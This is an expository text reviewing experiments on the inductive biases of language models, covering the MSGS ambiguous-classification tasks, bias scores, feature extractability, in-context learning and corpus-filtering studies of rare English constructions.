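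The model can learn the later task through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on labelled examples, or from a prompt that contains a few labelled examples and leaves its weights unchanged. The experimenter chooses a classification that ordinary text does not teach. English text has plenty of evidence about verbs that end in "-ing", but no evidence that sentences with such verbs belong in class 1. Only the new examples define the classes, and they fit more than one rule. The result describes the pretrained model as a whole, so it can't show whether a preference came from the architecture or from the pretraining text.

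### The Mixed Signals Generalization Set

Warstadt and colleagues built 20 tasks of this kind, which they called the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features:

| Kind | Feature | Sentence with it | Sentence without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept | The cats meow |
| Linguistic | Adjective | Lincoln was tall | Lincoln was president |
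| Linguistic | Control construction | Sue is eager to sleep | Sue is likely to sleep |
| Linguistic | Main verb ends in "-ing" | Cats who eat mice are purring | Cats who are eating mice purr |
| Surface | First word is "the" | The cat chased a mouse | A cat chased a mouse |
| Surface | More than a set number of words | The cat chased a mouse | The cat meowed |
| Surface | Contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse | That cat chased a mouse |
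| Surface | "The" comes before "a" | The cat chased a mouse | A cat chased the mouse |
| Surface | Title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse | The cat chased a mouse |

The control construction is the least obvious of these. In "Sue is eager to sleep", "eager" describes Sue, but in "Sue is likely to sleep", "likely" describes the possibility that she will sleep. The two sentences have the same sequence of word types, so a model has to know how "eager" and "likely" behave to tell them apart.

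For each task, a program generated sentences in sets of eight. The sets have a 2×2×2 layout: the linguistic feature is present or absent, the surface feature is present or absent, and the sentence comes from a template used in training or from a new one. The following simplified set pairs "main verb ends in '-ing'" with "contains 'the'":

| Template | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Sentence | Use |
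|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | yes | yes | Some men were denying that this girl broke the vase | Training, label 1 |
| Training | no | no | Some men denied that this girl was breaking a vase | Training, label 0 |
| Training | yes | no | Some men were denying that this girl broke a vase | Inoculation, label 1 |
| Training | no | yes | Some men denied that this girl was breaking the vase | Inoculation, label 0 |
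| New | yes | no | Reports that students built a school were pleasing some parents | Test |
| New | no | yes | Reports that students were building the school pleased some parents | Test |
| New | yes | yes | Reports that students built the school were pleasing some parents | Auxiliary |
| New | no | no | Reports that students were building a school pleased some parents | Auxiliary |

Every sentence contains exactly one "-ing" verb, so a model can't succeed by looking for the ending alone and has to find the main verb.

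The two test sentences are disambiguating examples. The two auxiliary sentences use the same new templates, but both rules give the same answer for each, so they test whether the model can apply whichever rule it learned to unfamiliar sentences. A third rule, "the first verb ends in '-ing'", also fits the training sentences in the table. It gives the same answers as "contains 'the'" on the test sentences, so a network that followed it would seem to prefer the surface rule. But the network would get both auxiliary sentences wrong, which would show that it was following neither rule. The actual tasks mostly draw on several templates for training and several more for testing, so a rule this simple is less likely to fit them.

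Testing on new templates also guards against memorization. A large network can learn to classify template sentences perfectly even when the labels are random, so a high score on more sentences from the training templates would be weak evidence that it had learned a rule. When a task depends on knowing particular words, such as which verbs are irregular, Warstadt and colleagues also used different words in training and testing.

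### What the control tasks showed

A control task trains the model on data in which only one feature distinguishes the two classes. MSGS has nine control tasks, one for each feature, and they also use new templates at test. Warstadt and colleagues scored models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If a model scored below 0.7 on a feature's control task, they excluded its results from every task that involved that feature.

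They tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained twelve of these themselves, three on each of four amounts of text ranging from 1 million to 1 billion words. The other was the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimated was pretrained on 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each version at three learning rates on every control task, and on every ambiguous task at four levels of inoculation, for a total of 3,471 runs.

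Models had almost no trouble with the surface controls. Most models, including those with little pretraining, also passed the controls for irregular verbs and the main verb. Models performed poorly on the controls for adjectives and the control construction unless they were pretrained on at least about 100 million words.

On fully ambiguous training data, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly adopted surface rules, although they could detect the linguistic features. Only RoBERTa-base adopted linguistic rules with any regularity, and Warstadt summarised its results as "50/50" in *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*. So these models needed at most about 100 million words of pretraining to detect the linguistic features, but more than a billion to begin preferring them.

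This finding is about models from 2020, the largest of which had 125 million parameters, or adjustable weights. The jump between 1 billion and 30 billion words might also be due to a change in the kind of text, because the twelve models trained on less data learned only from Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa-base also learned from news and other web text.

The average also hides large differences among the surface features. Most models ignored sentence length and followed the linguistic rule, even with no disambiguating examples, but they strongly preferred title case over the linguistic rule. When the competing cue was the presence of "the", only RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic rule. Testing a different five surface features could therefore have produced a different overall measure of surface bias.

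### Calculating the linguistic bias score

Warstadt and colleagues measured the model's preference with a linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers on the test sentences and the answers that the linguistic rule gives. The score is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule.

Call a sentence positive if it has the linguistic feature and negative if it lacks it. Let TP and TN be the numbers of positives and negatives that the model labels as the linguistic rule does. FN is the number of positives it labels 0, and FP is the number of negatives it labels 1. Then

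score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Suppose the test has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the model labels 80 of the positives and 70 of the negatives correctly. Then FN is 20, FP is 30, and

score = (80 × 70 − 30 × 20) / √(110 × 100 × 100 × 90) = 5,000 / 9,950 ≈ 0.50

When the two classes are the same size, the score is usually close to twice the accuracy, minus 1. Here, a score of 0.50 corresponds to an accuracy of 75%, so the model classified three out of four sentences according to the linguistic rule.

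A score near 0 is harder to interpret, because very different kinds of behaviour produce it. The auxiliary sentences separate some of them:

| Behaviour | Score on test sentences | Score on auxiliary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the linguistic rule | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the surface rule | −1 | 1 |
| Follows each rule on half of the sentences | 0 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Answers 1 only if both features are present | 0 | 1 |

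The last row corresponds to the "blue triangle" rule for blicks. It fits all the ambiguous training data, since the two features always occur together there. Every test sentence has only one of the two features, so a model using this rule answers 0 every time. The formula then requires dividing by zero, and software usually reports the result as 0. A model that follows each rule half the time gets the same two scores, so the experimenter has to look at the raw counts to tell the two models apart. If a model labels nearly all the test sentences 0, it is probably requiring both features. If it labels nearly all of them 1 but still gets the auxiliary sentences right, it is probably accepting either feature.

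Averaging over runs can also produce a score near 0, as it would have for the question-forming transformers, which fell into two clusters. *More Room for Language* (2024) avoids this by plotting each of its 20 runs separately for every pair of features.

Averaging over tasks can be more misleading still. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words of text, used 11 MSGS tasks in its 2023 evaluation. As *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023) explains, five of these were controls and six were ambiguous. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives an MSGS score of 0.26 for Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, and 0.24 for RoBERTa-base, and describes each task score as the mean over subtasks. If that mean includes the controls, a positive score need not indicate a linguistic bias. Suppose Llama 2 scored 1 on all five controls. Its mean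 on the six ambiguous tasks, x, then follows from

(5 × 1 + 6x) / 11 = 0.26

which gives x ≈ −0.36, a moderate surface bias. The winning entry in the main track scored 0.47, and the same calculation gives it about 0.03 on the ambiguous tasks. Perfect controls are a plausible assumption for most features, since *Mini Minds* (2023) found scores above 0.9 on all but one of them even for very small models.

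If this reading is right, Llama 2 preferred surface rules on these six tasks after pretraining on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than RoBERTa-base. So more text alone may not produce a linguistic bias. But the challenge removed sentences with rare words and used fewer than a third of the ambiguous tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the 2020 scores.

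### How much evidence changes the model's choice

Two models can both score −1 on ambiguous data when one has a slight preference for the surface rule and the other a very strong one. Inoculation can distinguish them. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with disambiguating examples that followed the linguistic rule. With 10,000 training sentences, that came to 10, 30 or 100 examples. The table shows when the linguistic rule began to overtake the surface rule:

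| Words of pretraining text | Disambiguating examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | already about evenly split with none |

Even a weak preference for the surface rule can persist despite a few such examples, because they barely lower the rule's accuracy on the training data. With 10 of them included, the surface rule still gives the right label for 99.9% of the training sentences. The examples also exclude rules that combine the two features. A sentence with only the linguistic feature and the label 1 contradicts "both must be present", and one with only the surface feature and the label 0 contradicts "either is enough".

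In terms of the odds formula, inoculation measures how much evidence it takes to overturn a prior preference. If the prior odds favour the surface rule by k to 1, and each disambiguating example multiplies the odds for the linguistic rule by r, the learner switches after about

n = ln k / ln r

examples. In the blick example, r was 99. The networks clearly gave each example much less weight than that. If r were 1.2, then 30 examples would overcome odds of about 240 to 1, and 100 examples would overcome odds of about 80 million to 1.

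Nobody knows the value of r for a neural network, and it probably differs between models, so a count of examples can't be converted into prior odds. The count can rank models that had the same training data and fine-tuning method, but a model may need fewer examples either because its initial preference was weaker or because it learns faster from each one. Description length also combines initial preference with learning speed. The comparison is also coarse because there are only three levels of inoculation, and the models trained on 10 million and 100 million words fall into the same interval.

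### Features that a model detects more easily

A control task shows that a model can detect a feature, but not how easily. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tests whether that ease predicts which feature a model will use. It measures ease by description length, under which a feature is easy to extract if a model trained to detect it quickly becomes accurate.

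Lovering and colleagues began with invented data, sequences of ten numbers labelled 0 or 1. In the initial training data, each sequence had both a target feature and a surface cue, or neither. The cue was always the number 2. The target feature determined the true label. In the easiest case, the sequence contained a 1, and in the hardest, its first and last numbers were equal. They then replaced some of the training data with sequences that had only the cue, labelled 0, and trained a small LSTM network on the result.

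Detecting the cue, the number 2, took about 0.4 kilobits. When the target was the number 1, which took 0.29 kilobits to detect, the network ignored the cue once 0.1% of the training data contradicted it. When the target was equal first and last numbers, which took almost 400 kilobits to detect, the network kept making errors on sequences that had only the cue, even when a large share of the training data contradicted it.

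Lovering and colleagues next tested pretrained models on English sentences. The models had to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 20 fine-tuning sets, each of which paired a grammatical rule with a cue such as sentence length or the tense of the verb. For each pair, the researchers recorded the smallest share of contradicting examples at which the model became almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the rule was easier to extract relative to the cue. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reverses the other.

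Lovering and colleagues tested the grammatical rule in isolation, and BERT and T5 were both over 99% accurate on all 20 pairs. Both models would have passed a control task with a cutoff on every pair, yet the amount of evidence they needed varied widely. To learn why a model prefers one rule, an experimenter therefore needs to measure how hard each feature is to learn as well as whether the model can learn it.

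These results suggest that some apparent preferences for surface rules are preferences for whatever is easiest to detect. That would explain why RoBERTa relied so little on sentence length, which *More Room for Language* describes as the hardest of the MSGS surface features to detect. A preference for easily detected features is still part of a learner's inductive bias, but unlike a general bias for surface rules, it predicts that the model will adopt the linguistic rule when the linguistic feature is easier to detect. Models did this in the experiments of Lovering and colleagues, even without any examples that contradicted the surface rule.

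The evidence is a correlation, and Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not show that ease of extraction causes the preference. They suggest testing this by first training a model to make a feature easier to extract, then checking whether it uses that feature more. Their measure of evidence is also strict, because a model that had switched to the grammatical rule but still made a few mistakes with it counted as not having switched. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the finding to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs.

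### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Many users never fine-tune a model. Instead, they put a few examples in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern, which is called in-context learning. Because the examples are so few, they often fit several rules. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used this ambiguity to test two versions of GPT-3: the original davinci, and text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions.

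A typical prompt contained eight positive reviews of films, labelled 1, and eight negative reviews of restaurants, labelled 0, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. The test used 1,200 reviews on which these two rules disagreed, such as positive reviews of restaurants. Si and colleagues reported the share of answers that agreed with each rule. The two shares add up to 1, so a share of 0.5 corresponds to a linguistic bias score of roughly 0.

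Both models strongly preferred sentiment to nearly every alternative, including topic, length and final punctuation. But on tasks with pairs of sentences, such as judging whether one follows from the other, davinci tended to use shallow cues like the number of shared words, while text-davinci-002 used the meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's instruction training may have included similar tasks. The labels in a prompt may therefore be less arbitrary than those in MSGS, because a model trained on many film reviews with binary labels could have learned that such labels usually mark sentiment.

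Neither model showed a clear preference between classifying comments by toxicity and classifying them by the group they mentioned. A share near 0.5 could mean that a model had no preference, or that it couldn't detect either feature from 16 examples. A control prompt in which only one feature distinguished the labels would tell these explanations apart.

Si and colleagues also measured how far various changes to the prompt could move the models towards the less usual feature. The table gives the average share of answers that agreed with that feature:

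| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Half of the examples are disambiguating | 65.5% | 51.6% |
| Labels name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction describes the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation follows each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |

The second row shows a form of inoculation. Half of the examples contradicted the usual rule, a far larger share than Warstadt and colleagues used, yet text-davinci-002 still followed that rule in almost half of its answers. However, only eight examples contradicted the rule, fewer than the smallest number used to inoculate RoBERTa. Comparisons between prompts and fine-tuning should therefore give both the share and the number of contradicting examples.

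For text-davinci-002, naming the feature in the labels worked slightly better than giving disambiguating examples. The model may have used the prompt mainly to recognise a familiar task, and a word like "short" may have identified that task better than eight examples. If so, the number of examples needed to change its answers would be a poor measure of how strongly it prefers one rule.

Newer models also respond to disambiguating examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested two Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion parameters, on prompts whose examples were ambiguous and on prompts whose examples identified a single rule. The models answered the same test questions more accurately when the examples identified the rule, and the gap generally widened with more examples. But the paper scored answers against one correct rule, so a wrong answer does not show which rival rule the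 model preferred.

### Extrapolating from a hundred examples

In MSGS and the GPT-3 experiments, the experimenter has to name two rival rules in advance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more open design. It tests whether a model that has learned to predict sequences generalises based on the hidden state behind them, such as the position on a game board.

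One of their tests used the board game Othello. They pretrained models on lists of moves from 20 million games until the models' top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. Then they gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned each model on 100 labelled lists of moves, and recorded the labels it predicted for other lists. They repeated this with 100 different random labellings.

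A hundred examples leave most positions unlabelled, so most of the test has no correct answers, and Vafa and colleagues measured consistency instead. If two orders of play lead to the same board, a model that generalises by boards should give them the same answer under every labelling. If they lead to different boards, it should often give them different answers. They scored each property on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

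They also had to exclude a simpler rule, which is to check only whether two lists contain the same moves in a different order. In randomly chosen games, two lists of moves almost never lead to the same board unless they are reorderings of each other, so a model using this rule would seem to track the board. They therefore used 210 openings that consisted of the same ten moves in different orders.

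The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to play legal moves had not given the model a bias towards boards. This seems to be partly because the model grouped together different boards that allow the same next moves. For such pairs, its second score fell to 0.46.

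Vafa and colleagues also report a result that complicates this conclusion. When they fine-tuned the transformers to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, pretraining raised accuracy from 75% to 96%, so the pretrained model must have learned a good deal that was relevant to the board. It seems to have used this knowledge when doing so helped it fit a larger training set, but not when extrapolating from a hundred arbitrary labels.

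In the paper's best-known test, a transformer learned to predict planets' positions along simulated orbits almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsensical. A simple method given the true masses and distances recovered Newton's law from the same examples, so the examples contained enough information to identify the law.

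That comparison does not show that the transformer could work out the distances. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the transformer's failure to how its input was represented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of initially random numbers, so neighbouring bins started out no more alike than distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. The best linear readout from these lists accounted for 86% of the variation in a planet's coordinates, and the fine detail was badly distorted. A model cannot calculate the force without accurate distances, so the orbit test in effect lacked a control task.

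Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from accumulating. The model's representations then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, a linear readout recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With two positions, the reverse was true. They did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so their results show what the models represented but not which quantities the models would use to generalise.

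Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the force test on three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The masses are constant within a solar system, so under Newton's law one known force F₁ at distance r₁ from the sun determines the force at every other distance r:

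F = F₁ × (r₁ / r)²

Most of the predictions were poor. The models may have failed to think of gravity, or they may have thought of it and made mistakes calculating hundreds of values. A control prompt that named the quantity would help distinguish these explanations.

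## Removing the evidence from natural text

Ambiguous fine-tuning data reveals the preferences of a model that has already learned from a great deal of text. To find out what a model would do if it had never been trained on a construction, an experimenter has to change that text. Experimenters usually take a large body of natural text, remove the direct evidence for one construction (training examples of the construction that the test will use), and train a new model on the rest.

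The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the direct evidence so exactly that a program can recognise it.
2. Find it with a word list or a parser, a program that labels the grammatical relations between the words of a sentence.
3. Delete the sentences that contain it, or rewrite them so that they no longer do.
4. Add other text until the filtered corpus is as long as the original.
5. Check samples by hand to estimate how much the program missed and how much it removed by mistake.
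6. Train several models from random starting weights on the filtered corpus and several on the full text, and give them all the same test.

The models trained on the full text serve as a control. If they also fail the test, a failure after filtering cannot be attributed to the missing evidence.

*Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 15 grammatical phenomena, using tests from BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs. In one test, which resembles the example of the labels on the bottle, the model has to prefer "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to "A sketch of lights don't appear". Its filter deletes every sentence in which a prepositional phrase separates the subject from its predicate. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt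 the filters and found that this one matches 18% of the sentences in the Wikipedia corpus that Patil and colleagues used. The filter for sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" matches fewer than one in 10,000.

Dai and colleagues reported that removing all the direct evidence generally had a modest effect on accuracy. Patil and colleagues concluded that models can generalise from indirect evidence, meaning training examples of other constructions that bear on the one being tested.

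### Deciding what to remove

That conclusion depends on how broadly the experimenter defines direct evidence. Three of the 15 filters remove a construction only when it contains words from the test. For example, the filter for agreement between a word like "those" and its noun deletes a sentence only if the noun is one of 450 on a list from BLiMP, so "those products" stays in the corpus because "products" is not on the list. A model that passes this test has extended a pattern to new words, but its training data still contained many examples of the pattern.

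Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, separated these cases by adding evidence instead of removing it. They inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text. In one test, the model had to prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself", after training on one of three kinds of sentence:

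| Name used by Oba and colleagues | Training sentence |
|---|---|
| Direct | wug has devoted herself |
| Lexically indirect | wug is painting herself |
| Syntactically indirect | wug judges her work |

Syntactically indirect sentences rarely led to the right choice, even after 100 occurrences. For some phenomena, lexically indirect sentences also failed. By the definition above, the first two rows both count as direct evidence, because they contain the same construction with different words.

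This result need not contradict Patil and colleagues, because the two studies tested different abilities. Oba and colleagues measured how well a model learns a fact about one new word, since it can learn that "wug" is feminine only from sentences that contain "wug". The models that Patil and colleagues tested already knew the words and had to use them in a construction they had not seen in training.

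Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Under the Influence*. They filtered much larger corpora, of up to 5.6 billion tokens. One of their four phenomena was the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negative context, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Training on the filtered text instead of the full text reduced accuracy on minimal pairs testing these words from 86% to 54%, where chance is 50%. With 1.3 billion tokens or more, filtering reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four phenomena.

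Sindlinger and colleagues chose phenomena that they expected to depend on specific examples, and they trained only one model per condition. On one phenomenon, word order in questions with "which", even the model trained on 5.6 billion unfiltered tokens scored 59%, so filtering could not have lowered the score much. Their results therefore do not overturn the earlier ones, but they make it unlikely that indirect evidence is enough for every construction.

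### What the rest of the text still teaches

Removing the direct evidence does not make the remaining text neutral between the rival rules. If each training sentence contributes its own factor to the likelihood ratio, the odds formula becomes

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio from direct evidence × ratio from indirect evidence

Filtering sets only the middle term to 1. The last term can still be large even if each sentence contributes very little. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 10 to 1 against the correct rule, and the filtered corpus contains 1,000 sentences that each favour the rule by a factor of 1.01. Together, the sentences multiply the odds by about 21,000, so the learner ends up favouring the rule by about 2,100 to 1. An experimenter who saw only the final behaviour might conclude that the learner was biased towards the rule, although it started out biased against it.

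Filtering can also create evidence, because training to predict text lowers the probability of a construction that never occurs. This does little harm when both sentences in a minimal pair contain the removed construction. "Two fluffy dogs" and "fluffy two dogs" both have two modifiers, so removing phrases with two modifiers makes both less probable. The effect matters more when the experimenter compares a removed construction with one that is still in the text.

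### "A beautiful five days"

English normally puts a number before an adjective, as in "five beautiful days". It also allows "a beautiful five days", in which a singular article goes with a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald studied this construction in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) because it is rare enough to remove almost completely. They found 2,448 instances among the 11.5 million utterances in the BabyLM Challenge's 100-million-word corpus.

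They searched for the construction with a pattern based on parts of speech. To estimate how many instances it missed, they hand-labelled the results of a much looser search, and they refined the pattern until it found 17 of 18 genuine instances. With such a small sample, a search that misses one instance in five would still find at least 17 of 18 about 10% of the time, and it would have left about 600 instances in the corpus.

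Misra and Mahowald tested whether such leftovers could explain their results. They replaced 300 of the 2,448 instances with a scrambled version, such as "a five beautiful days", instead of removing them all. If 300 leftovers were enough to teach a construction, the models should have learned the scrambled order, but their scores hardly changed. This suggests that 300 leftovers are unlikely to explain the results, though the experiment did not test 600.

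The test used 2,027 instances that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the training text. Each came with four corrupted versions:

- a five beautiful days (wrong order)
- beautiful five days (no article)
- a five days (no adjective)
- a beautiful days (no number)

The score compared the model's probability for a phrase with the probability the phrase would have if its words occurred independently at their usual frequencies:

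score = (1 / length) × log [P(phrase given the preceding words) / product of the word frequencies]

Dividing by the word frequencies keeps a phrase from scoring high just because its words are common. A model passed an item only if the correct version scored higher than all four others.

Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without the construction passed 47%. The n-gram models passed none, even when trained on the full corpus. A model that gave all five versions random scores would rank the correct one first, and so pass, 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25%, the probability of winning four independent coin tosses, but the four comparisons are not independent because they all involve the correct version. The 47% result is well above both figures.

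When the researchers replaced every instance with the order "five beautiful a days", models passed the test for that order only 37% of the time. These models had seen the order about 2,400 times in training, but they learned it less well than other models learned an order they had never seen.

Something in the rest of the text must have helped, or the models must have had a bias towards the real order. Misra and Mahowald looked for helpful evidence by removing other constructions. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens, and they included a control in which they removed a large amount of unrelated text.

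Some constructions treat a measurement as a single unit even though its noun is plural, as in "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go". Removing these 62,744 cases from the training text, along with the original construction, made unseen instances of "a beautiful five days" 36.5% less likely on average. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look more similar to the original construction, had almost no effect.

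The other important source was word frequency. In the corpus, an adjective is about 14.6 times as likely as a number to follow "a" or "an", which gives "a beautiful five days" an advantage over "a five beautiful days". When the researchers removed enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after the article, the neural models' score fell, as did that of a 4-gram model, which the other removals had barely affected. The 47% therefore reflects at least one grammatical source of indirect evidence and one surface source, and the experiment does not show how much the models' own bias added.

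The models also learned from whatever direct evidence they had. When Misra and Mahowald kept half of the original instances, models generally did better if those instances had many different adjectives and nouns than if they repeated the same few. The number of remaining examples therefore doesn't fully describe the direct evidence in a partly filtered corpus.

### Verbs that resist the passive

Speakers of English accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, compared two hypotheses about how a learner could discover such exceptions without correction. The learner might notice that a verb is common in the active and rare in the passive, or that the verb doesn't describe an action that affects its object. For example, a meeting that lasts an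 hour doesn't change the hour.

They measured each verb's resistance to the passive by its "passive drop", which is how much more probable the active sentence is than the passive one under a given model. After training on 100 million words of web text, transformers produced passive drops that had a correlation of 0.91 with human ratings across 28 verbs, compared with 0.68 for a trigram model. A model can therefore learn much of the pattern from short word sequences, which is unsurprising because the test sentences contain strings like "was lasted by".

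To test the first hypothesis, Leong and Linzen altered the training text so that ordinary verbs had the same ratio of active to passive uses as exceptional ones. Their parser found 3,279 active and 1,146 passive uses of "drop", and 723 active and four passive uses of "last". They cut "drop" to 3,253 active and 18 passive uses to match the ratio for "last", about 181 to 1. They did this for 12 pairs of verbs and trained five models on each altered corpus.

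In all 12 cases, the altered verb's passive drop rose by 2 to 4 points on a logarithmic scale, while other verbs showed no significant change. The models had learned from missing sentences, as the argument about gaps predicts. But the altered verb became as resistant as the verb it imitated in only one case, and there the other verb's passive drop had also fallen. Models therefore probably use other evidence besides the ratio.

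Leftover evidence may account for some of the shortfall. Leong and Linzen checked 500 strings that looked like passives and found that the parser had missed 24. They also found 10 mistakes among 500 sentences that the parser had labelled as passive. These error rates are low, but even a low rate can matter when so few examples are meant to remain. If the parser missed passives of "drop" at the same rate, nearly 60 stayed in the corpus in addition to the 18 that the researchers chose to keep, and the models saw about four times as many as planned.

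To test the second hypothesis, the researchers changed the subjects and objects that a verb appears with. For example, they replaced "dropped" with "lasted" in some active sentences, so that "last" appeared with the subjects and objects of "drop". They removed an equal number of the original active sentences containing "last" to keep its frequency constant. With 70% of the active uses replaced, the passive drop of the altered verbs fell by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 0.2 for unrelated verbs. The change was consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last". Most uses of "last" have no object, as in "expect it to last", and the researchers left these unchanged, so the 70% replacement altered only 9% of its total uses.

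Finally, they added an invented verb that occurred only in the active. Its passive drop rose as they increased the number of examples from 0 to 2,000, which again supports the first hypothesis. The second hypothesis predicts a smaller passive drop for a verb that describes actions with a strong effect on their object, such as robbing or frightening, but the invented verb had a slightly larger drop in such contexts (p = 0.049). Leong and Linzen conclude that frequency and meaning both contribute, but only the experiment with existing verbs supports the predicted role of meaning.

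### "Two fluffy dogs"

*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) adapts the test that Culbertson and Adger gave to people, in which training phrases have one modifier and test phrases have two. The modifiers are demonstratives such as "those", numerals and adjectives. The word order in "two fluffy dogs" reflects how the modifiers group with the noun, unlike the order in "fluffy two dogs".

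The researchers started with a corpus of Wikipedia text and used a parser to find every noun with more than one of these three kinds of modifier. Such nouns appeared in 148,367 sentences, about 2.5% of the total. The researchers replaced each of these sentences with versions in which every noun had at most one modifier. A sentence with "those two dogs" would become one with "those dogs" and another with "two dogs", so models could still learn how each modifier combines with a noun. This created 664,272 new sentences, about 4.5 for every one removed, so the surrounding words were also repeated several times.

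The researchers trained transformers of three sizes, with five random seeds each. For the test they took 150 phrases from natural sentences, 50 for each pair of modifier types, and compared the original order with the reverse. If c stands for the preceding words, M₁ and M₂ for the modifiers in their original order, and N for the noun, the strength of the preference is

Δ = log P(M₁ M₂ N | c) − log P(M₂ M₁ N | c)

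A positive value means that the model prefers the order people use. All three sizes preferred it overall:

| Parameters | Items with the human order preferred | Average Δ | Demonstrative + numeral items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 76.0% | 1.12 | 94% |
| 110 million | 73.3% | 1.11 | 94% |
| 350 million | 70.0% | 0.87 | 80% |

An average Δ of 1.12 means that the human order was typically about three times as probable as the other. The differences between the sizes were not significant.

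Much of the effect came from phrases like "those two dogs". Since each pair of modifier types had the same number of items, the overall figures imply that the models chose the human order on only 63% to 67% of the remaining items. Their preference for the human order was weakest when a demonstrative was combined with an adjective, as in "those fluffy dogs", where human learners typically show the strongest preference.

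The result is also harder to interpret than the human one. Culbertson and Adger placed the modifiers after the noun, where grouping and English word order lead to different orders. Before the noun, both lead to the same order, "two fluffy dogs". A model could therefore succeed by following a surface rule such as "demonstratives first, then numerals, then adjectives", or through a looser tendency to put certain words at the start of a phrase.

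The rewritten corpus still contained evidence for such a rule. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld did not count "the" and similar words as modifiers, so phrases like "the two dogs" remained. "Those" appears in many of the same places as "the", and a model that treats them alike will prefer "those two dogs" to "two those dogs". This would fit the unusually strong preference for demonstratives before numerals, but they did not test this explanation. One could test it by removing phrases with "the" and a numeral and retraining the models.

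### Which word pairs the checks covered

The researchers did look for several other kinds of leftover evidence. They began with how often each type of modifier occurred in the rewritten corpus, either anywhere or after its noun:

| Modifier | All uses | After the noun |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 4,185,588 | 29,725 |
| Numeral | 1,266,334 | 65,773 |
| Demonstrative | 124,234 | 0 |

Demonstratives were by far the rarest, so the models' strong preference for placing them before numerals does not simply reflect how common they are. Demonstratives also never followed a noun, whereas numerals sometimes did, as in "step 5". This might encourage a model to place demonstratives further from the noun than numerals. But it would also encourage a model to place them further from the noun than adjectives, and the models' preference was weakest for demonstratives with adjectives.

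The filter would have missed phrases in which the numeral stands in for the noun, as in "Those two were very fast", which show directly that "those" comes before "two". The researchers searched for such phrases and found none, which is surprising for such ordinary wording in about 100 million words. Because the search relied on grammatical labels, a parsing error could hide a phrase from both the filter and the search. A plain text search for "those two" and "these two" would be a useful second check.

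The last check measured how strongly modifiers are associated with nouns. Earlier work had suggested that people place adjectives close to the noun because particular adjectives tend to go with particular nouns. The usual measure of this is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than by chance. Average PMI with the noun was 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for demonstratives, so placing more strongly associated modifiers closer to the noun would give the human order.

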